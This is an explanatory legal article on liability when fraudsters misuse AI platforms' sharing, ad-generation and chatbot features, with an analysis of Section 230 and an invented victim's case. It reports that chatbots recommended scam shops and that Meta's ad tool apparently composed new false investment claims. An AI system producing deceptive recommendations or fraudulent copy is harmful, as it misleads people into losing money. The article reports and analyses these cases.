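# Who Is Liable When Fraudsters Use an AI Platform's Features

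## How do fraudsters use AI platforms' features, and who could be made to pay?

An AI platform is a service that lets the public generate content with an AI model and, in many cases, publish or share it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the largest. The term also covers advertising systems that write an advertiser's copy, as Google's and Meta's now do. Fraudsters use these services much as other customers do, without needing to hack anything. They use generation features to write text, imitate a voice or lay out a web page, and sharing features to publish the result at an address on the platform's own domain.

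The fraudster clearly owes the victim the money, but collecting it is hard. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) traces the costliest type of online fraud, cryptocurrency investment scams, largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. A court judgment in Madrid or Chicago is worth little against such a group. In practice, the dispute is therefore among parties who did not commit the fraud: the AI company, the platform that sold the advertisement, the bank that moved the money, and the victim, who bears any loss the law does not shift to someone else.

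### Four patterns of misuse

Liability depends a good deal on who composed the false content, where the victim encountered it and how much the AI company could see. Fraudsters' uses of AI platforms differ on all three.

Some fraudsters publish a malicious page through a sharing feature, so the victim's browser shows a genuine chatgpt.com or claude.ai address. Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, a study for the browser-security firm Push Security, explained that this appeals to fraudsters because filters that judge a link by its domain's reputation let the page through, and a careful user who checks the address finds nothing wrong. Legally, the AI company resembles a web host here, since it stores a customer's page and shows it to strangers. It differs from a host in that its own model may have written some of the page, and the page uses the company's name to gain trust.

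An advertising platform is more involved in the fraud when its own AI tool writes the scam advertisement. The advertiser enters a product and a link, and the tool proposes headlines, text and pictures. The platform then sells the space, chooses who sees the advertisement and charges a fee, usually per click. The parties to American lawsuits against Meta over scam advertisements dispute how far such help makes the platform liable for the content.

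A fraudster who exploits chatbots' false answers needs no account on the AI platform. A fake shop or a false customer-service number on the open web is enough if a chatbot repeats it to someone who asks. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). Five months later, the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned against it. These rates probably do not carry over to ordinary shopping, because certain questions, such as a request for a brand's regional website, drew bad answers more often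 than others. The important fact for liability is that the AI company's system, not the fraudster, wrote the recommendation.

Lastly, a fraudster can make something on one service and use it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run the personas in them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Those people saw no sign of Anthropic, although their conversations passed through its model. A developer can see even less of a fraud when a criminal runs a voice-cloning program on their own computer and then phones the victim. Americans reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which the caller mimics a relative in trouble, according to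 the FBI.

### The share-link campaigns of 2026

Most of the detailed evidence concerns malicious pages on chatbot domains. In December 2025, the security firm Kaspersky (2025) described how criminals bought Google search ads that led Mac users to a shared conversation on the official ChatGPT site. The conversation looked like an installation guide, and readers who followed it installed password-stealing malware. On 10 May 2026, Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at the Trendyol Group, reported a similar campaign that used Claude's share links, according to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026).

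*Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, by the security firm Trend Micro, is the fullest account. It covers one campaign from 8 April to 14 June 2026. For the first month, the operators bought Google ads that led to fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free web host. On 6 May they began to move to Claude's shared chats, and in the last wave, from 21 May, every visit that Trend Micro recorded went to claude.ai.

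Trend Micro puts the reach at over 2,000 victims, and that number needs care. The six waves add up to 2,530, but the unit is a traffic hit, meaning a visit to a malicious page. Some unknown fraction of those visitors went on to install the malware, and some fraction of those lost money. Only about 626 of the visits went to Claude's share links, so the part of the campaign for which Anthropic could conceivably answer is about a quarter of the whole. (The firm could also count only the visits that its own monitoring caught, so the true traffic may have been higher.)

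In late May Maharaj described a more elaborate version. The fraudster used ChatGPT's code-rendering feature to display a complete web page that imitated a service notice, with a button that led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain. Push Security saw this at several of its customers but published no victim count. The difference could matter in court because ChatGPT did more than store a conversation when it turned the fraudster's code into a working page.

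The firmest infection figure comes from Huntress, another security firm, which found a remote-access trojan, malware that lets an intruder control a computer, at 29 organisations on 21 and 22 July 2026. An ad on Microsoft's search engine Bing led to a public Claude "artifact", a document or small program that Claude makes and Anthropic hosts, according to TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain*. The artifact drew more than 7,000 views before Anthropic removed it. By then, Anthropic had put a disclaimer on artifacts saying that the content came from a user and that nobody had verified it. The disclaimer did not protect these 29 organisations, which weakens the argument that a warning label is a sufficient precaution.

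In September, fraudsters used a custom GPT, a chatbot that a user configures and publishes on ChatGPT's site. Keverenge (2026) reported in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing* that Huntress linked at least 40 incidents to the page the chatbot sent people to, but could confirm only two infections that began with the chatbot itself. OpenAI reportedly removed it on 25 September. Two days later, researchers found another from the same campaign.

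The companies' known responses have mostly been to remove content and block accounts. After Trend Micro notified it, Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the shared chats and began work on further safeguards for the sharing feature. After a user flagged a malicious ad in March 2026, Google removed it and suspended the advertiser, according to 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*. The ad led to a page on Squarespace, an ordinary web host. The advertiser on record had passed Google's identity check but may not have placed the ad, since criminals also take over other people's advertising accounts.

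Many liability rules depend on what a company knew, and the timing of public reports weakens the AI companies' position. Kaspersky published its findings on ChatGPT nearly five months before the operators moved to claude.ai, and Albayrak's public report came five weeks before the last activity in Trend Micro's data. However, knowing that criminals abuse share links is different from knowing about a particular page, and the operators kept making new ones. Trend Micro counted at least 45 distinct shared chats in one wave and at least 61 in the next. If the law requires a company to remove only the pages it knows about, many of these would have stayed up long enough for the fraud to work.

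A duty to guard against a known method would require more, perhaps the steps Trend Micro suggested. Anthropic could screen for shared chats that contain installation commands and receive visitors from paid ads, and Google could more strictly verify ads that point to shared chats. Trend Micro did not test how many legitimate programming tutorials such a screen would flag.

### How much money is at stake

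No official figure covers only fraud committed through AI platforms' features. The closest is the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI, which numbered 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That was about 4% of the $20.877 billion in losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that year. Total losses were up 26% from 2024, and about $17.7 billion of the 2025 total was fraud.

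That 4% could be too low or too high. The FBI believes many victims did not notice that AI was used, so they could not report it. Its evidence is that investment scams cost over $8 billion in all, while those in complaints that mention AI cost $632 million. This is weak evidence, since plenty of investment scams need no AI. Some complaints that mention AI may also describe a fake "AI trading" product and involve no AI. The label does not show whose tool the fraudster used, or whether an AI company wrote, hosted or recommended anything. Only 42 malware complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $1.2 million, but a victim whose passwords were stolen first might well report identity theft instead.

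### Ana's case

Ana is an invented victim whose case makes the rules easier to compare. She lives in an EU country. She searches for a chatbot's desktop app and clicks the ad at the top of the results. The ad leads to a page that a fraudster has published on the chatbot's own domain through the sharing feature. She follows the instructions there and installs malware. The fraudster transfers €7,000 from her bank account, takes €3,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet on her computer, and destroys the only copies of her family photographs. For the American rules, we assume the same thing happened to her in the United States.

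Her three losses are of different kinds. The bank transfer went through without her consent, which greatly affects whether her bank must refund it. No bank handled the cryptocurrency. Both sums are likely to count as pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts in many countries hesitate to make anyone pay for such a loss when they caused it only by carelessness. The loss of the photographs seems more like property damage, but they have almost no market price.

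Between the thief and Ana stands a chain of businesses, each with a part in what happened.

| Party | Its part | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Plans the deception and takes the money | Unknown, probably abroad |
| Model developer | Trains the AI model and sets its safeguards | The chatbot company |
| Business that built the tool | Turns the model into a product for the public | The chatbot company |
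| Host | Stores the malicious page and shows it to visitors | The chatbot company, plus the host of the malware file |
| Advertising platform | Sells the ad and decides who sees it | The search engine |
| Bank or other payment service provider | Carries out the transfer | Ana's bank and the bank that received the €7,000 |

The chatbot company fills three of the six roles here, which is typical of the share-link campaigns but not of AI fraud in general. In the dating-app case, Anthropic was the model developer, while the studio both built the tool and deceived people. Legal rules usually depend on a party's role, so a company may be protected as a host but not as the maker of a product, even when both descriptions fit the same page.

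Each business also saw a different part of the fraud. The search engine had the ad and its destination, the chatbot company had the page, and the bank had an unusual transfer. As for the thief, Trend Micro found that the campaign's installer stopped if it detected a Russian keyboard setting. Security researchers often take such a check as a sign that the criminals avoid victims close to home. This suggests what region the thief may be in, but it doesn't identify anyone Ana could sue.

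### What it means to be liable

Ana's claim against the thief rests on direct liability, which is liability for one's own wrong. Against the businesses in the chain, she will often have to argue secondary liability, which is liability for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. Secondary liability is usually harder to establish. Courts commonly look for some knowledge of the wrong and some real contribution to it, so a criminal's use of a product does not by itself make the seller an accomplice.

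Her lawyer may try to avoid that difficulty by arguing that the business itself did something wrong. For example, the chatbot company may have been careless to let strangers publish unchecked pages under its name, or the bank may have broken its own duty to return a transfer that Ana never approved. If a chatbot had recommended a fake shop to her, the direct claim would be easier to make, because the company's own system would have produced the misleading words. More than one business may be liable for the same €7,000, but Ana can recover it only once. The business that pays her may then seek a share from the others.

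A business can also escape payment because no rule makes it liable or because it is immune. In the first case, it may have owed Ana no duty or done nothing careless. In the second, the law blocks Ana's claim even if she could otherwise have won. Lawyers call an immunity a safe harbour when it protects an intermediary from liability for other people's content. In the United States the main one is Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Its EU counterpart is the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online intermediaries. The exemption protects a service that stores users' information, but the protection ends if the service knows of something illegal and fails to act.

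Immunity is valuable to a company partly because it can end a lawsuit before the company has to hand over internal documents. But a company that loses its immunity can still win the case. Ana still has to prove that the chatbot company did something it is legally liable for, even if an American judge rules that Section 230 does not cover the page she saw. The same is true in the EU. The DSA defines when a host is exempt, but whether a host without the exemption is liable depends mostly on other laws, many of them national.

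Compensation is separate from punishment. When a regulator fines a company, the money normally goes to public funds, so even a fine of many millions could leave Ana without the €10,000 and the photographs she lost. Some regulators can also order refunds, but victims cannot count on it. A regulator may also need to prove only that the company's systems for handling scams were inadequate, not that they caused Ana's loss. A company can therefore break its public duties without owing her compensation, and the reverse is also possible.

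## Does Section 230 protect an AI company in the United States?

An American judge hearing Ana's claim against the chatbot company would probably begin with Section 230, which gives online services immunity for information that someone else provided. Whether it applied would depend largely on who wrote the words that deceived her. For nearly thirty years, courts have protected services that store, sort or recommend what other people write, but only recently have they had to consider services that write the text themselves. Two federal trial judges in California have allowed claims over scam advertisements to proceed despite Section 230 because Meta's software, including AI tools, allegedly helped to write or shape the ads. No appeals court had reviewed that reasoning by August 2026.

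### The elements of the immunity

The key sentence of Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, a defendant qualifies for this protection if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information comes from another information content provider. Judge Ryan Nelson set out these three conditions in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), in which members of the Rohingya minority sued Meta over Facebook posts that they said had incited violence against them in Myanmar.

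A chatbot company almost certainly provides an interactive computer service. The term covers services that let multiple users access a computer server, which a chatbot's website clearly does.

Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends on the duty the plaintiff says it broke, not on what the claim is called. Publishing includes reviewing and editing other people's content and deciding whether to put it up or take it down. If Ana argued that the company should have screened shared chats for malicious commands, she would be treating it as a publisher. Calling the sharing feature a defective product would probably not help her. The Rohingya plaintiffs tried a similar argument about Facebook's design, and Nelson held that their harm still came from what other people had posted. He contrasted *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's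 speed survived because the filter could encourage reckless driving without any third-party content. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports that in April 2026 the state's highest court let Massachusetts sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly keep children hooked. That theory is also a poor fit for a loss caused by one fraudster's page.

Being notified of harmful content does not end a company's immunity, at least in the Ninth Circuit. At common law, a distributor such as a bookseller could be liable for a defamatory book once it knew what the book contained. Nelson noted that his court no longer distinguished between publishers and distributors for online services. A chatbot company that left a malicious page up after receiving a report about it could therefore still be immune, provided that someone else had supplied the page.

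That proviso causes trouble for generative AI. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A fraudster and a platform can therefore both be providers of the same page, in which case the page does not come only from "another" provider. A platform may also be immune for one part of its site but not another. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, cites *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which the Fourth Circuit let claims proceed against a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly made them inaccurate. The court applied the statute separately to each claim and each piece of information.

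The company has to prove all of this because Section 230 is an affirmative defence. On a motion to dismiss, early in a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. A plaintiff can therefore get past the immunity by alleging facts that put one of the conditions in dispute. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case against Meta has not found that its AI tools wrote anything.

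### Material contribution and neutral tools

Nearly every online service helps create its users' content, even if only by providing a text box. Courts needed a way to distinguish ordinary help from co-authorship, and the Ninth Circuit developed its approach largely in two cases about questionnaires.

In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), an unknown person posted a fake profile of the actress Christianne Carafano on a dating site with her contact details, and she received threatening messages. The site's long, partly multiple-choice questionnaire had shaped the profile, but the court held the site immune because the impostor had provided "the essential published content".

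*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) concerned a website that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and their preferences for a housemate on the same points. Housing law allegedly forbade such questions. The court denied the site immunity for requiring the answers, which it called a material contribution to what made the profiles unlawful. But it kept the immunity for an open "Additional Comments" box in which some users had volunteered discriminatory remarks. As Villanueva explains, the prompt was generic and did not encourage anything illegal.

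Under the test from these cases, a contribution is material only if it relates to what makes the content unlawful. The *Roommates.com* judges said that a website could correct a user's spelling and keep its immunity, but would lose immunity if it deleted "not" from a user's sentence and made a harmless statement libelous. They also said that a service does not materially contribute by offering "neutral tools", which users can put to proper or improper purposes.

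Until recently, this left scam victims with little hope. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), Facebook users alleged that Meta had solicited ads from advertisers it knew were breaking its rules. The Ninth Circuit let their contract claims proceed but held that Section 230 barred the others. It reasoned that vetting ads is a publisher's job and that Meta's solicitation had not contributed to what made the ads fraudulent.

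### From carrying scam ads to writing them

Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, overcame this obstacle by suing over how Meta's software makes ads. From 2019, scammers used his name and likeness in Facebook ads for fake investments, many of them in cryptocurrency. He sued in a California state court in 2021 and lost on Section 230 grounds in 2022, according to *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, on Eric Goldman's blog. He then amended his complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court.

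Forrest alleged that scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software determined what the finished ads looked like. The software allegedly mixed and matched images and text, and used generative AI to turn an ad into versions more likely to engage the audience. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case in full. He acknowledged that Forrest had not clearly alleged how the tools worked, but said they might have contributed to the illegal parts of the ads, and Meta could not disprove that on a motion to dismiss. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a prominent defender of Section 230, thought that other judges would have demanded clearer allegations first. His criticism seems fair, because if allegations this vague are enough, almost any company with a modern advertising system could lose its immunity for the early part of a case.

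On 10 August 2026 the court found that Meta had been grossly negligent in failing to preserve data about how it optimised the ads. For ads with incomplete records, the parties must now assume that every optimisation Meta's tools created ended up in a finished ad. Forrest therefore no longer has to prove that the tools altered each particular ad, which he could hardly have done without the missing data, but he must still show that some of the changes contributed to the fraud.

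### Why *Bouck* and *Suddeth* came out differently

On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, who sits in the same federal district as Pitts, decided two more cases against Meta. Both concerned "pump and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock, wait for victims to drive up the price, then sell their own shares. Ads on Facebook and Instagram drew people into WhatsApp groups, where impostors recommended Chinese penny stocks. Seeborg allowed one case to proceed despite Section 230 but blocked most of the other.

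The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* were investors who had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings that ended up nearly worthless. They said that the scammers had used three of Meta's tools:

- Flexible Format selects the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will perform best.
- Dynamic Creative takes a set of pictures, videos and pieces of text and combines them in new ways for different viewers.
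- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text, alter images and insert buttons, such as a link to join a WhatsApp group.

With these, the scammers allegedly ran at least 86 variations of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reproduces much of Seeborg's reasoning. He began with what made the ads unlawful, the false statements that induced people to click. The investors alleged that Meta helped build the ads by "literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text", and he held that Section 230 does not protect that degree of participation. He drew on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool repeated that claim and added new copy, including an invitation to "start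 earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such lines without inspiration from the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

Meta relied on *Carafano* and argued that its tools were neutral. Seeborg answered that a service may structure the information its users provide but not "create the information itself". *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, on Tushnet's blog, quotes the passage.

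In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs were investment professionals whose names and faces scammers had used in fake endorsements. They argued that Meta had helped develop the false message by amplifying it, because its algorithms targeted the people most likely to respond. Judge Seeborg of the Northern District of California rejected this argument in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), calling it "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements. Meta's tools may well have helped the scheme succeed, but they were neutral as to content, and the scammers had used them for illicit purposes.

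He was following Ninth Circuit precedent. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the appeals court protected a website that had recommended discussion groups to a man who then bought the drugs that killed him. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), it protected a dating app that had matched an underage boy with men who assaulted him. Because the court treated recommending and matching as neutral, it is difficult to argue that showing an ad to a receptive audience is not.

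The two March rulings are fairly consistent, because amplification brought existing lies to more people, whereas Advantage+ Creative allegedly added new ones. The boundary is less clear for Flexible Format and Dynamic Creative, which mostly rearrange material. That looks a lot like what the questionnaire did in *Carafano*. Seeborg nevertheless observed that the court in *Forrest* had treated optimising an ad's appearance as enough to defeat the immunity. He did not have to decide whether he agreed, because the investors had also alleged that AI wrote ad text.

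How the lawyers drafted their complaints also mattered. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs said that the scammers had uploaded the creative material, and they never alleged that Meta helped to make it. Seeborg gave them 21 days to amend. The scammers in both schemes may well have used the same tools. In *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its June response to a suit by the Consumer Federation of America, Meta again stressed that the federation had not alleged that the company created any scam ad or contributed to its deceptiveness.

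The Reuters experiment is limited evidence about the *Bouck* ads because it shows only what the tool wrote for a journalist. The investors would still have had to prove which sentences in the 86 variations came from Meta, but Seeborg dismissed the case under federal securities law in June 2026, before they reached that stage.

### Can a tool that writes be neutral?

Some lawyers think that *Bouck* drew the line in the wrong place. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that a generative tool is as neutral as one that suggests keywords or picks an audience, because its output depends on what the user types and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises an article in which Louis Shaheen similarly reasons that a generative platform is immune because its outputs stem from its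 users' prompts, although he considers that result harmful.

A tool isn't neutral just because it works the same way for everyone. Roommates.com asked every user the same questions and still lost its immunity for those questions. The critics can reply that the site required answers that were allegedly unlawful in themselves, while Advantage+ Creative does not. They can also point out that the truth of an advertising claim often depends on facts only the advertiser knows. An offer of steady weekly income could be true if it came from a firm hiring cleaners. On this view, the person who asked for an ad promising 10% a week supplied the fraudulent idea, and the tool only put it into ordinary sales language.

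This argument is serious, but the statutory definition counts against it. A company that is responsible "in part" for creating information is a content provider, even if the user is also responsible. Fraud also requires a false representation, and a fraudulent idea deceives nobody until someone expresses it. In the Reuters test, the journalist's request, as Seeborg described it, did not mention any system, so Meta appears to have provided the statement about a "proven system."

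The reply is much stronger when the tool invents facts than when it only changes the style. If a tool makes up a track record, it has done something close to deleting the "not" in the *Roommates.com* example. Shortening the advertiser's own false promise and putting it in larger type makes the fraud more effective, but the promise was already false. One ad can contain both kinds of change, so a judge needs to look at each change rather than ask only whether the tool "generated" the ad.

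No court has properly defined a neutral tool. Goldman notes that the *Roommates.com* opinion used the phrase five times without defining it, and he doubts that any tool is neutral. He compares Forrest's allegations with those in *Goddard v. Google*, an older search-ad case that Google won. His blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* offers one way to read *Bouck*, which is that the immunity covers what a model repeats verbatim from a user or a source, but not what it newly composes. This rule would be easy to apply, since anyone with the records can compare the input with the output. Taken literally, though, it would remove protection from a spell-checker that made three harmless corrections.

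Baran and colleagues also object to calling Meta the ads' creator. They say Seeborg could have denied the immunity on the narrower ground that Meta had materially contributed. A company that counts as the creator may face direct claims, including some for false advertising that require no proof of intent, while a company that only helped would normally have to know about the fraud to be liable. Losing the immunity does not by itself make Meta liable, so the March ruling decides less than they fear, though their worry is reasonable.

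Some people close to the question seem to doubt that Section 230 immunity covers a chatbot's own words. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, doubts it does, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, then facing a lawsuit over its chatbots, had tried a number of defences but not Section 230. Neither fact carries much legal weight, because judges interpret the text Congress passed rather than a drafter's views decades later, and a defendant may leave out an argument for tactical reasons.

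### *Anderson* and the appeals courts

A plaintiff who cannot show that the platform wrote anything might instead argue that the platform's recommendation was its own speech. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, accepted that argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl other users' videos of a "Blackout Challenge" that encouraged viewers to choke themselves, and she died attempting it. The Supreme Court had recently said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform makes its own expressive choices when it selects and orders other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. The girl's mother was therefore not suing over information provided by "another", which is all that Section 230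 covers.

The *Suddeth* plaintiffs' claims might well have survived under that approach, because Meta's algorithms chose who saw the scam. Other courts have refused to adopt the approach. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, cites *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), in which a New York appeals court warned that it would expose platforms to practically unlimited liability. The court split 3–2, according to *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* on Eric Goldman's blog.

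In *Doe 1*, a Ninth Circuit panel followed precedent and ruled for Meta, but all three judges thought that their court had stretched the immunity too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by one colleague, wrote that *Anderson* was correct and urged a larger panel to reconsider the court's precedents on recommendations. That could change the rule on amplification in the circuit where Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters.

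Even so, *Anderson* would probably not help Ana against the chatbot company, because she reached the fraudster's page through a search ad, not a recommendation from the chatbot. The Third Circuit suggested that TikTok would have looked more like a host for other people's videos if the girl had found the challenge by searching for it. The decision is more relevant to the search engine that selected the ad, although it did so in response to Ana's query.

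None of these appeals concerned text written by an AI model. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still described Section 230's application to the output of new generative AI products as an issue of first impression, meaning no precedent settles it. *Forrest* and *Bouck* are trial-court rulings, so other judges can reject them.

The Ninth Circuit may take years to give a binding answer. On 10 August 2026 the court held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, 2026) that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. The court reasoned that the statute "merely provides a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026) and does not confer a right to avoid the lawsuit. A company denied that protection must now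 usually hand over its documents and perhaps go through a trial before it can appeal, so it may prefer to settle. The question could reach the Ninth Circuit sooner if the *Bouck* investors appealed their dismissal. Meta could then raise Section 230 again, because an appeals court can uphold a dismissal for a reason the trial judge did not use, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Doe 1*.

### Who wrote the page that Ana saw?

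The Meta cases didn't involve shared chats, so applying them to Ana's case takes some extrapolation. Suppose the fraudster typed a prompt, the chatbot replied with an installation guide, and the fraudster published the conversation through the sharing feature. The company then stored the conversation and showed it to Ana.

The company would argue that it was a host. The fraudster chose the subject, decided what to publish and bought the ad that brought Ana to the page. The chatbot writes installation guides for many honest people, and the sharing feature publishes whatever a user selects. The page was dangerous because it contained a malware-installing command that the fraudster had supplied. If the fraudster had written the guide with another company's chatbot and pasted it in, the company would have a very strong claim to immunity as the host. It would argue that the use of its own chatbot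 should not change the result.

Ana would argue that the company was a co-author. Its model wrote the guide, including the false statement that the command would install the genuine app. Storing the page afterwards does not restore the immunity, because Section 230 protects a company for hosting information that came from "another", and part of this information came from the company itself.

Her reading is better than the company's if the model wrote the falsehood, but not if it only repeated it. The likely result therefore depends on how much of the wording the fraudster wrote.

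| What the fraudster supplied | What the model did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole page, as text or code | Repeated or displayed it | Immune |
| A full draft containing the false claims | Corrected, shortened or translated it | Probably immune, since the draft was already false |
| A malicious command and a request for a guide to it | Wrote the steps and explained what the command does | Uncertain |
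| Only the aim, such as a page posing as an official installer | Wrote the false statements | Probably not immune, if the court follows *Bouck* |

The fake service notice that Maharaj found on ChatGPT would belong in the top row if the fraudster wrote the code, because turning someone's code into a working page is roughly what a web host and browser do together. If the fraudster described the notice and ChatGPT wrote the wording and the code, it would belong in the bottom row, although the page would look the same to a visitor.

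A fraudster has good reason to work in the way the uncertain row describes. He might tell the chatbot that a certain command installs the app and ask for a beginner's guide. The model then repeats the lie in different words and adds reassurance, for example that it's normal for the computer to ask for a password. The company would argue that the falsehood was the user's and compare the model to a translator. Ana would argue that the reassurance was new and helped persuade her. On Seeborg's reasoning, that would probably get her past a motion to dismiss, but she would later need to prove it. A court could also treat parts of the page separately, as the judges in *Roommates.com* did with that website, and hold the company immune for the command but not for the model's statements about it. Ana would then have to show that she ran the command because of those statements.

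She might find the evidence easier to get than Forrest did. A shared conversation often shows the prompt beside the reply, so a court can see who wrote what. A published artifact may show only the finished product, and then the company's logs become important. The company bears the burden of proof on Section 230, and after the August ruling in *Forrest* it would be unwise to fail to keep those logs once it expects a lawsuit.

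A court would look at who actually composed an artifact, so Anthropic's notice attributing the content to a user would not decide whether Section 230 applies. Crowell & Moring advises platforms to label AI output and user content separately, which would give the court a more accurate record. Screening shared pages with AI would not put Anthropic's immunity at risk. Crowell & Moring cites *Ryan v. X* (2024), in which a California federal court held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate content. Anthropic could therefore scan shared chats for installation commands, as Trend Micro proposed, although Section 230 does not require it to.

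The immunity looks weakest when a chatbot recommends a fake shop to someone who asked an honest question. The company could argue that it was passing on information from the fraudster's website, and that argument would have some merit if the chatbot had only quoted the site. A recommendation in the model's own words is harder to attribute to anyone else. Villanueva makes a similar point about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, when users ask it whether a viral video is real. Even if another user posted the video, Grok's answer is separate information that X's own system produced.

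## Without immunity, what must a victim prove in an American court?

If Section 230 does not protect the chatbot company, Ana still has to prove a claim against it, most likely under state law. California law is the natural example because the main AI companies are based there. She could argue that the company knowingly helped the fraudster, that it was careless, or that it broke a promise to her, but all three claims are difficult to prove. Judges want proof that a company knew of the particular fraud before they treat the company as an accomplice. They often refuse compensation for money lost through a company's carelessness, and they rarely read a company's rules against scams as a promise to stop them.

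*Bouck*, the penny-stock case against Meta, is the best guide to how a court might treat such claims when an AI tool allegedly helped to write the scam. In March 2026 Judge Seeborg let the investors proceed with claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment (a claim to recover Meta's gains rather than the investors' losses). In June he dismissed the whole case for a reason specific to securities, so his March reasoning was never tested at trial.

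### Aiding and abetting fraud

California makes a person liable for someone else's fraud if he knows that the other's conduct is wrongful and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". The victim must therefore prove that someone committed fraud, that the defendant actually knew about it, and that the defendant's help was substantial.

To prove fraud, a victim must show that someone knowingly made a false statement in order to deceive, and that the victim reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The victim doesn't have to identify or sue the fraudster.

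The defendant's knowledge must concern the particular fraud. The *Bouck* investors alleged that Meta had faced lawsuits over similar schemes and had acknowledged that scammers were using celebrities' images. According to Tushnet's blog, Seeborg agreed with Meta that such general awareness is not enough under California law. Kaspersky's 2025 findings about shared ChatGPT conversations would not be enough either, since they concerned a method rather than a particular page.

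Substantial assistance is easier to show if the plaintiff can prove knowledge. Seeborg accepted that even routine operations can count as substantial assistance if the defendant knows what they are being used for. A bank that processes a transfer is normally doing its job, but it may be an accomplice if it knows the transfer is part of a fraud.

### When does a company know what its software has seen?

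Meta relies heavily on software to review ads, so perhaps no employee saw the ones in *Bouck*. Seeborg acknowledged that a court often can't infer knowledge just because a fraud passed through a routine review. In many financial cases, the plaintiff has had to show that the defendant knew something more about the fraudster. He thought the *Bouck* investors did not need to, because the ads were "facially ridiculous". In one, a senior Bank of America strategist appeared to offer free stock tips with impossible daily returns on behalf of "AI Investment". He held that if that ad had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta actually knew it was fraudulent.

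Meta replied that its automated systems could miss violations. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance just because a program did the first check. He also thought Meta might have known earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns. Meta was still denying knowledge in April in a related case, *Irving*, according to Law360's *Irving et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

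Eric Goldman objects on his blog that Seeborg never settled when a machine "knows" something. Seeborg may have meant that Meta was wilfully blind, meaning that it deliberately avoided learning the truth. But Goldman points out that automated screening is now common, and that the judge did not explain why using it amounts to wilful blindness. Tushnet adds that the ruling penalises a company for reviewing ads with software when it could have chosen not to review them at all.

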